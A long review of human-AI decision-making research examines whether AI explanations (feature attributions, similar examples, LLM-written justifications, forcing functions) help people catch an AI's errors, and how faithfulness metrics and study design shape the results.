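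No explanation can show that a loan applicant will repay, because two people can submit identical applications and only one of them repay. Yet in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, people who saw examples did better than the AI even though they could not verify its answers, apparently because they could see its past mistakes. Fok and Weld's rule that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's answer is therefore probably too strict. They do allow that an explanation can sometimes help by revealing an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning, and a record of past mistakes on similar cases works in much the same way.

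In a January 2026 experiment reported in *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues showed 208 people eight factual claims each, with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true and its degree of certainty. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could check the verdict by opening the two documents it was based on. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, another saw a written explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

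Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than any other source of information. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the explanations did not significantly change how often they used it. The explanations did reduce the share of people who opened every document, from 83% in the group without explanations to 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. People seem to have substituted the explanation for some of the evidence, which saves time but means trusting the AI's summary of it.

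The documents were a click away on the same screen. In earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, people had to follow links to outside websites, and only 10% to 28% did. The cost-benefit account would predict this difference, although the studies also differed in other ways. The experiment cannot show how much the documents protected people from wrong verdicts, because every group had them.

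### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can explain a prediction in fluent prose that is easy to read but may be hard to check. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) tested such explanations on 320 people. Half judged whether people earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether students would pass a course. GPT-4o made the predictions and was right about 70% of the time. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

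The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. The results supported neither prediction. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the AI's prediction alone. The increase was not significant with somewhat persuasive explanations, and it tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

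An explanation can be convincing even when people can't verify it. Because the AI was usually right, following it more often should have raised accuracy slightly. Accuracy did not rise, and a later analysis of the data suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions increased about as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more, so people became worse at telling the two apart.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect the newer explanations to produce very different results, but they did not test them on people. The explanations in the study also came from a single exchange, so the results may not apply to a system that can answer objections.

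### Making people think first

If users skip the checking, a designer can make it harder to skip. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions with an AI:

- People had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion.
- They had to give their own answer first and could then change it.
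- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation gave each replacement's reduction in carbohydrates and similarity in flavour, values the researchers intended to be comparable to SHAP scores. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation straight away, and others had no AI.

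| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI and explanation at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all the meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without an AI were still right far more often on those meals. Over all the meals, the forcing functions brought no measurable gain. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. For the other three quarters, the figures imply that people chose correctly about 72% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestion at once, and about 67% with forcing functions. People who think harder about advice also reject more of the good advice. Like the boxes on the bird photographs, forcing functions are therefore most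 useful where missed errors are especially harmful.

The forcing functions made people less satisfied, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. People found them significantly more complex. Ratings for trust (3.72 out of 5, against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system (3.62 against 3.78) were slightly lower, but neither difference was significant. There is stronger evidence that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its design by user preference could easily end up with the one that helps users catch the fewest errors.

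The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, they improved from 2% to 11% on the full task, which required identifying both the ingredient to remove and its best replacement. Other people's improvement, from 3% to 6%, was not significant, although both groups became better at finding the ingredient to remove.

Thinking more cannot help much if the explanation contains nothing that would reveal the error. Participants in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* had to think aloud about every case, yet they still followed most of the AI's wrong advice when shown feature attributions. Buçinca and colleagues did not test forcing functions with similar examples. A follow-up experiment could require loan officers to compare the AI's predictions for similar borrowers with what those borrowers did before deciding,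 which would take only a few seconds.

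## Whether the explanation is faithful to the model

Even an officer who studies an explanation carefully may be misled about how the model works, because LIME and SHAP only approximate what a complicated model does. Fok and Weld mention poor approximation as one suggested reason why explanations so seldom improve decisions. If that were the main reason, more accurate explanations would remove much of the conflict between the experiments.

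### Faithful but unconvincing, convincing but unfaithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other.

When LIME highlighted the snow behind the wolves, the explanation was faithful because the model did use the snow, but it was implausible to anyone who knew how a wolf differs from a husky.

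In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages, and had some of them highlight the words that justified their answers. They then showed these highlights to other people as if an AI had produced them. The highlights overlapped by only about a fifth with attribution scores from a real language model. Yet people rated them 1.2 points more helpful, on a five-point scale, than highlights from integrated gradients, a method that traces the model's answer back to the words in its input.

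### Removing the top-ranked features

Researchers cannot look up how much each feature mattered to a neural network, so they test attributions indirectly. A common test removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. A larger fall indicates a more faithful ranking.

Suppose a new version of the loan model uses three features: a stable job, a high income and savings. Its output is 0.60 for an applicant with none of them. Savings add 0.06. Having a stable job, a high income or both adds 0.12 in total, so an applicant with all three features gets 0.78.

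Suppose a model's output for a woman is 0.78. One explanation ranks her savings as the most important feature, and another ranks her job first. Removing her savings lowers the output to 0.72, while removing her job leaves it at 0.78 because her high income is enough to keep it there. By this test, the explanation that ranks savings first is more faithful. But removing both her job and her income lowers the output to 0.66, twice the drop from removing her savings, and a test that removes one feature at a time misses this combined effect.

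Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything the model learned from, such as a photograph with a grey hole in it, and the output may fall because of the hole. One remedy is to remove the features from all the data and retrain the model. Katakam did this with data on incomes and credit-card defaults, replacing between 5% and 50% of the features with their averages. Five attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, performed almost equally, and their ranking differed between the two datasets. But this test ranks features by their average score over many cases, so it provides little evidence about whether the explanation for one applicant is right.

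Artificial data let a researcher check an explanation against the features that determine the right answer, but a model trained on the data may use other features. In Katakam's hardest task, 14 of the 20 features had no effect on the right answer. LIME gave these 14 features 63% of its total score and SHAP gave them 50%, while spreading the score evenly would have given them 70%. The network was right about all its training cases but only 84% of new ones, so it had probably learned some of the noise. A method that faithfully reflected this would do worse on the test. Katakam left out the cases that the network got wrong, because the network may have used different features to reach those answers.

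### Different scores for the same applicant

For the applicant with a job, an income and savings, SHAP and LIME give these scores:

| Method | Job | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| LIME, if each removed feature halves a version's weight | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| LIME, if each removed feature cuts the weight to a tenth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

All the rows are correct. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. The job contributes 0.12 when it is added before the income and nothing when it is added after. LIME with the steeper weights mostly compares the applicant with versions of her that lack one feature, and removing only the job does not change the model's output. A loan officer would conclude from the first row that all three features count equally, but from the last row that only the savings count for much.

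Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, expect LIME and SHAP to give different explanations even when both are faithful, because the two methods make different assumptions. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which methods gave different top features, ranked features differently, and gave different results for whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Methods that randomly sample altered copies of a case can also give different scores when run twice on the same case.

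Bove and colleagues report that disagreements between explanation methods confuse users and can lower their trust in the whole system. These disagreements also allow abuse, since a lender can choose whichever method makes an unfair decision look most acceptable.

### Different verdicts on the same explanation

A better test would settle which scores to believe if researchers agreed on one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compared three existing criteria. In each, s(x) is the model's output for the case x, and R is the set of features that the explanation picks out as important:

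- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). A large fall is good, because it suggests that the model needed these features.
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). A small fall is good, because it suggests that these features were enough.
- Infidelity = the average of (predicted fall − actual fall)² over many changes to the case. The scores themselves supply the predicted fall, and a low value is good.

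The loan applicant shows how the first two can conflict:

| Feature picked out | Output without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 0.78 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Savings | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

By comprehensiveness, the explanation that names her savings is more faithful. By sufficiency, the one that names her job is.

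Infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester removes one feature at a time, LIME with the steeper weights does better than SHAP, because it predicts almost no fall in the model's output when either the job or the income is removed, and the output doesn't fall in either case. If the tester removes all three features at once, SHAP is exactly right, because its scores add up to 0.18, which matches the fall from 0.78 to 0.60, while LIME's add up to about 0.08.

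Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They do not measure how often this happens with real models. In their view, "accurately represents the model" is an incomplete instruction, and whoever tests an explanation has to decide which changes to try, which responses count in its favour and how to combine them.

A US lender that turns down an applicant must give the principal reasons in a notice, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP. They found that the purpose of the notices supported some of the procedure's design choices but did not settle others.

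### What faithfulness means for similar examples

A similar example is faithful if the model also treats it as similar to the present case. Twin systems are designed to find such examples by taking their weights from the network, whereas a search on raw features can return applicants whom the model treats quite differently.

Such neighbours can still be good evidence about what will happen. Suppose the loan model uses only years in the job and debt, while the search compares whole applications, including the employer. The search finds ten earlier applicants who worked for the same struggling airline as the current applicant, and seven of them defaulted. Their debts varied widely, so the model had given them probabilities of repayment from 35% to 90%. These cases do not explain why the model gave the current applicant a 78% probability, because it does not use the employer, but the officer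 should still want to know about them.

A perfectly faithful search would have missed the airline, because it would have ignored the employer just as the model does. It would have found people with similar jobs and debts at many different companies, most of whom repaid. Faithful neighbours are better for learning how the model works, but neighbours chosen on other grounds may be better for finding relevant factors that the model leaves out, as long as the search matches people on something related to repayment.

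Examples helped most in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which selected neighbouring cases by straight-line distance, apparently without using weights from the model. But the AI's past errors on those cases were real regardless of how the cases were selected.

If the screen labels the airline workers as the reason for the AI's prediction, the officer will wrongly conclude that the model uses applicants' employers. A heading such as "similar past applicants" would avoid this mistake.

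### Experiments with incorrect explanations

If unfaithful explanations cause the mixed results, people should do worse when researchers deliberately give them wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues found something close to this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They recruited 136 people, many through birdwatching and conservation groups, and used a short test to divide them into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person named the species in 12 photographs, and could change each answer after seeing an AI's answer and explanation. The AI was right about six of the birds. Half of the explanations were "correct" and half "incorrect", both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

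Some participants saw a written description, which counted as incorrect if it got a fact about the predicted species wrong, such as giving a cerulean warbler a grey head. The others saw the three most similar training photographs, without their species names. These counted as incorrect if at least two showed a species other than the predicted one.

| Non-experts' final accuracy | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
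|---|---|---|
| Written description | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Similar photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

Experts reacted differently. When they had first identified the bird correctly and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 57% of the time with "incorrect" photographs but only 29% of the time with "correct" ones. The three "correct" photographs all showed the species the AI had wrongly chosen, which misled people who could otherwise identify the bird.

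These results show that the content of an explanation matters, but they do not test faithfulness. The search for similar photographs used features the AI had extracted, so a set that did not match the prediction could still accurately show which photographs the AI treated as similar. In one case, the AI misidentified a Tennessee warbler as an orange-crowned warbler, and all three photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers had to count this explanation as incorrect because it contradicted the prediction, even though it pointed to the right answer. The written descriptions had a similar problem because the researchers checked them against a bird guide, not the model.

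The design also paired mismatched photographs with right and wrong answers equally often, so people could gain little by treating a mismatch as a warning. In ordinary use, mismatched photographs would probably come with wrong answers more often.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ran a cleaner test. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked them to predict whether a simulated AI would put each line in class A or class B. The answer depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained either a peak or a valley. Other peaks and valleys of about the same size made that stretch hard to find, but a heatmap marked it. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that it only partly covered the right stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it:

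| Heatmap's overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The groups with 70% and 55% overlap did significantly worse than the group with a perfect heatmap (100% overlap), and hardly differed from each other. The comparison between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive because the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 15 points.

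An unfaithful attribution can stop people from learning how a model works, but even a perfectly faithful one was often not enough to teach them. Of the 51 people shown perfect heatmaps, 23 correctly predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, while many of the others did little better than chance. People were also poor judges of what they had learned. In the two groups with the worst heatmaps, 40% and 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps.

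### Does a higher faithfulness score mean a more useful explanation?

Most real attribution methods differ less in faithfulness than the extreme conditions Baer and colleagues tested, and studies of real methods give little support to the claim that more faithful explanations are more useful to people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues showed people images with a classifier's answers and saliency maps, then asked them to predict its answers for new images. They measured usefulness as people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of a baseline group. According to Baer and colleagues' review, the study found no clear link between how faithful a method was and how well people predicted the classifier's answers. On some datasets, people did worse with the more faithful methods, perhaps because their maps were more complicated.

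Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, concludes that saliency maps are good enough to find a model's biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. One explanation he proposes is that the maps show "where" but not "what", a limit Müller also described. Making the maps more accurate would not add the missing information.

The absence of a link is only limited evidence that faithfulness does not affect users. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods in such studies also differ in appearance and complexity, and that the differences in faithfulness between them were often small. If criteria for faithfulness conflict, a score based on any one of them may also be too crude to predict anything. These studies therefore suggest that small improvements in faithfulness are unlikely to help users much, but they do not rule out harm from badly unfaithful explanations.

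### The model's rule and the task's rule

People in these prediction experiments had to work out what the AI would answer. A loan officer already knows that, because it is on the screen, and needs to find out whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues separate the two problems with three functions:

- f(x) is the task's rule, which gives the true answer for case x, such as whether the applicant will repay.
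- g(x) is the model's rule, which gives the model's prediction.
- z(x) is the model's error, which is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree.

A faithful attribution describes the model's decision rule (g). It can help people predict the model's answer when they cannot see it, as in the experiment with the wavy lines. Once they can see the answer, they still have to judge whether it is wrong (z), and a description of g helps with that only if they know something from elsewhere about the rule that determines the correct answer (f).

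Baer and colleagues' simulated AI was always right, so its rule matched the task's, and learning one meant learning the other. A real model's rule can differ from the task's. If a model identifies wolves by the snow behind them, an explanation that highlights the snow is faithful to the model, but it is useful only to someone who notices that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf.

Chen and colleagues prove that explanations calculated from the model alone cannot reveal its errors to a person who knows nothing of the task. The proof does not cover explanations that include past outcomes. They recommend adding information about the true answers (f) and the model's errors (z). A system that detects fake hotel reviews could add, for instance, that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important word. Similar examples shown with their true outcomes already give some information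 about f, and adding the model's past predictions gives information about z.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The question-answering study by Pafla and colleagues suggests that people often fail to spot a wrong answer when its explanation is convincing. In the main part of the study, 136 people each judged whether eight answers about short passages were correct. Four of the answers were wrong, and every explanation supported the answer it came with. Participants correctly judged 95% of the right answers but only 52% of the wrong ones.

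People were most accurate, at 81%, with the highlights they rated least helpful, which came from integrated gradients. Accuracy was 72% with highlights made by other people and 79% with no highlights. People who found the explanations more helpful tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.26), and so did people who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Pafla and colleagues suspect a form of confirmation bias, in which people approve of highlights on the words they would have chosen themselves.

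The study does not establish that helpful explanations lowered accuracy. The differences in accuracy between the kinds of highlighting were not significant (p = 0.28), with only about 15 people per group. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has missed an error will naturally find the explanation for it helpful. And because half the answers were wrong, a person could do well just by being suspicious.

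### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A faithful explanation does not guarantee better decisions, because an accurate account of a wrong prediction can look reasonable. An explanation can also help without being faithful. The airline workers would help the loan officer even though the model does not treat them as alike. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the route on the screen did not have to match any real model's reasoning, because a route that crosses a wall is wrong however the AI found it.

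Faithfulness matters when a user judges the advice by the model's reasons. An officer who rejects a recommendation because the explanation gives too much weight to a postcode has found a flaw only if the model used the postcode that way. Unfaithful scores could therefore explain some of the cases in which attribution didn't help, but even faithful scores wouldn't give the officer any evidence about the applicant that the model lacks.

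Baer and colleagues propose independently varying whether the AI is right and whether the explanation describes it correctly, to measure how much of the problem is due to unfaithful explanations. The experiment could show whether people notice a flawed rule when an explanation reports it accurately, and whether they do better or worse with an explanation that fits the task but misrepresents the AI.

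## How the design of a study changes its result

The same reaction to an explanation can raise people's accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another, depending on how often the AI is right. Researchers often choose that rate. They also choose when participants see the advice, what counts as success and how much they earn for a right answer.

### The accuracy of the AI

In a yes-or-no decision, a person is correct after accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. If the AI is right with probability p, then

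accuracy = p · (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − p) · (1 − share of wrong advice accepted)

Suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right advice by a and acceptance of wrong advice by b. Subtracting the old accuracy from the new one gives

change in accuracy = p · a − (1 − p) · b

The same explanation can raise people's accuracy in one study and lower it in another because the AI is right more often in the first. For example, an explanation might make loan officers accept right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often, which means they have become worse at telling the two apart. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the officers' accuracy still rises by 3 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 15). If the AI is right 62.5% of the time, their accuracy falls by 2.5 points (0.625 × 5 − 0.375 × 15).

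The two effects cancel out when b/a = p/(1 − p). Here b is three times a, so the explanation makes no difference to accuracy when the AI is right 75% of the time. If an explanation makes people accept more of the AI's advice, with equal increases for right and wrong advice (a = b), accuracy changes by (2p − 1) · a, which is an improvement whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the second term should be multiplied by five. The explanation that added 3 points at 90% then does more harm than good (4.5 − 7.5 = −3). The formula also needs adjusting when a question has more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

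### Three experiments that seem to disagree

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) asked crowd workers whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
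| AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Both kinds of explanation seem useful, attribution slightly more so, but the gains could come from people accepting more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong. People working alone did no better than guessing, while accepting every answer would have scored 87%. By the formula, if acceptance of right and wrong advice rose equally, a rise of about 14 points would produce the heatmap's whole gain of 10.6 points. A rise of less than 4 points would produce its 2.8-point lead over similar reviews.

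People with heatmaps followed 78.7% of the AI's answers. Given their accuracy, this implies that they accepted about 79% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, people followed 73.4% of the answers, which was also significantly more than without highlighting. People followed the AI more often with the real heatmap than with the random one, but the real one may only have been more persuasive. Even a false statement that the AI was 50% accurate made people follow it more often than no statement did.

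Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tried to make people and the AI closer in ability. Their participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, after 20 practice cases with feedback. Next to each fact about the person, the screen showed how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than that. Participants alone were right 63% to 65% of the time, and the AI 75%.

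SHAP scores made no significant difference to accuracy, or to how often people switched to the AI's answer (p = 0.66). But only nine people saw the scores, and the comparison groups were just as small, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. People also had less to gain from agreeing with the AI. The same 14-point rise in acceptance would have added about 7 points to accuracy here, compared with 10.6 in the hotel experiment.

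Bansal and colleagues selected test items so that the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. The AI judged 84% of 50 beer reviews and 84% of 50 book reviews correctly, and it answered 65% of 20 law-school questions correctly. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw LIME highlights were right 88% of the time.

The AI in the beer experiment was right 84% of the time, hardly less often than the one in the hotel experiment, so the AI's accuracy cannot explain why highlights raised people's accuracy in the hotel experiment but not in the beer one. The difference came from how much correct advice people were rejecting without explanations. The hotel participants scored 61.9% without explanations, so they can have accepted at most 71% of the AI's right answers, and explanations could have raised that share by 29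 points or more. The beer participants scored 89%, so they must already have accepted at least 87% of the right answers, which left room for a rise of at most 13 points. Explanations also made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, on both beer reviews and law-school questions.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people did 5 points better with highlights than with confidence alone. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly, so the AI's errors were easy to see. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right. Of those whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% said they mostly ignored the AI. One had followed its advice at first but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers".

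These experiments are therefore compatible. Explanations raised accuracy where people often rejected advice from an AI that was much more accurate than they were, and made little difference where people already accepted most of the right advice. In the hotel experiment, one sentence about the AI's accuracy did at least as well as either kind of explanation. Bansal and colleagues list the 74.6% from the group shown that sentence among earlier results on explanations, although the group saw no explanation.

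### More errors than users would meet

Participants often see an AI that makes far more mistakes than the real model does. This is because researchers can measure overreliance only when the AI gives wrong advice, and a model that is right 95% of the time makes, on average, fewer than one error in 15 cases.

Researchers raise the AI's error rate in a study in several ways. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. If the confidence scores are accurate, the model is right on about 75% of these cases, compared with about 84% of ordinary cases. Spillner and colleagues found that even simple models could predict student dropout with over 95% accuracy, so they simulated a less accurate one.

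The table compares four experiments. Its last two columns show how high the ratio b/a can go before an explanation starts to lower accuracy.

| Experiment | AI right in the study | AI right on ordinary cases | Limit for b/a in the study | Limit for b/a on ordinary cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud study, incomes | 62.5% | 80.8% | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, incomes | 75% | 84% | 3.0 | 5.3 |
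| Spillner and colleagues, students | 73% | over 95% | 2.8 | over 19 |
| Bird photographs with matching boxes | 50% | about 85% | 1.0 | 5.7 |

If an explanation's b is four times its a, it would lower accuracy in all four studies but raise it in ordinary use of all four models. An explanation that makes people more suspicious can raise accuracy in a study and lower it in ordinary use, as with the boxes on the bird photographs.

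The calculation assumes that people would react to each piece of advice as they did in the study, but they probably would not, at least if they find out how their decisions turn out. The book-review participants stopped listening to an AI that was wrong one time in six, and people who see one error in twenty may stop checking the advice altogether. Researchers can at least report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can work out the result for an AI of any accuracy.

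### Answering before or after seeing the advice

In a March 2026 experiment by Spillner and colleagues, about half of the 298 people who completed it saw the AI's prediction at once. The others first gave their own answer and could change it after seeing the prediction. People who answered first were more likely to accept a wrong prediction, although answering first should protect people from being swayed. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high (p = 0.001), which would raise an acceptance rate of 50% to about 61%. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

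Earlier results suggest the opposite. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had to answer first, and the forcing functions that Buçinca and colleagues tested in a task about meals also reduced overreliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that their own participants were more open to a second opinion because they had already spent time on a case. Nobody has tested this, and the studies differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

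The order of events also changed what explanations did to reported trust, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Prediction shown at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Prediction and explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Trust was slightly lower with explanations under the first procedure and higher under the second, and the difference in effect was significant (p < 0.01). A team that used only one procedure would therefore have reached a different result depending on which it chose. Since most studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis asked participants to answer first, published findings on trust may not apply to products that show their advice straight away.

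### What researchers count as success

Measuring trust with a questionnaire gives different results from measuring it through behaviour, even in the same people. In the student experiment, the correlation between reported trust and the share of predictions people accepted was only 0.25, so one explains about 6% of the variance in the other. People who said they knew more about university studies reported more trust in the AI, but they did not follow it more often.

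Two measures of behaviour can also give different results. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often people's final answers matched the AI's and how often people switched to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing. People who saw the AI's confidence, SHAP scores or nothing extra differed significantly in switching (p = 0.028) but not in overall agreement (p = 0.54). If people start out agreeing with the AI 70% of the time, a 20-point rise in switching raises overall agreement by only 6 points, which a small study can easily miss.

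Ratings of usefulness are a poor guide to accuracy. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that one of the researchers wrote or adapted from a textbook. When the AI's confidence was low, the explanations also included reasons for its second choice. On beer reviews, 70% of people with these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of people who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for law-school questions. Accuracy was not significantly higher with the explanations than with confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

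Some experiments replace the decision with a proxy task that is easier to measure, such as guessing what the AI will answer. Bansal and colleagues cite *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that such tasks can favour the wrong explanation. In that study, people could also prefer one explanation but make better decisions with another. Baer and colleagues' experiment with wavy lines used a proxy task of this kind, so it cannot establish which explanation leads to better decisions.

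The choice of summary statistic affects how large a benefit looks, even with one measure of success. Senoner and colleagues report that heatmaps cut the circuit-board inspectors' median error rate to a fifth. Measured by average balanced accuracy, the heatmaps cut errors to about a third. Both improvements are large, but comparing the median figure with another study's averages would exaggerate the difference.

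### Who takes part and what they earn

Studies also give participants very different financial incentives to be careful. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3, however well they did. Lai and Tan paid 5 cents per review plus 2 cents for each right answer, so a worker who got 16 reviews right instead of 14 earned an extra 4 cents. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correct judgement of a beer or book review, plus 50 cents for scoring above 90%. Someone who got 46 out of 50 reviews right therefore earned 70 cents more than someone who matched the AI's score of 42.

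Bansal and colleagues designed a bonus that participants could not earn by copying the AI. Their explanations still did not improve on the AI's confidence score, which suggests that low pay is not the main reason explanations fail. Paying people to be careful is not enough when the explanation gives them little useful information.

Screening changes who is in the sample. Only 35% of the crowd workers who tried the law-school task passed the screening questions and finished. The results therefore come from people who were better at such puzzles, or more patient, than most crowd workers.

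Expertise should matter most when it gives people information that the AI lacks. In their first experiment, which had 72 participants, Zhang and colleagues removed marital status from the data for one version of the AI and told half of the participants that they could see this feature but the AI could not. These participants did not trust the AI measurably less, which was reasonable because removing marital status, the most important feature, had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. The experiment shows how hard it is to give crowd workers a real advantage over a model trained on the same table, though a loan officer who has met the applicant may have one.

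Personality has not reliably predicted results either. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained more from the forcing functions on the full meal task, but in Cau and Spano's loan experiment such people were not significantly more accurate than others.

### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. This helps when the studies have small samples, but it cannot separate effects that the original comparisons mixed together.

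*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), the analysis covered 44 studies from only nine papers, and explanations worked better with text than with tables. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) similarly found that explained AI improved performance on classification tasks, but that the explanations were not the main reason.

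A larger analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* by Haag (2026), pools 4,589 participants and compares decisions made with AI advice and explanations to unaided decisions. It therefore measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanations. In the hotel experiment, the advice alone added 10.8 points.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that reported the accuracy or other performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

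The benefit of combining a person with an AI depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when that was the human, and fell short of it by 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same design for each task and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule advice.

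Vaccaro and colleagues' result on explanations is less decisive than it sounds, because it comes mostly from comparing experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and these can differ in many other ways. Also, if explanations help in some designs and hurt in others, the average effect would be close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

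*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer analysis by the same team, seems to contradict the 2024 one. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and, as of October 26, 2026, had extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). It was smaller for crowd workers than for other participants (p < 0.001), a difference the 2024 analysis had not found.

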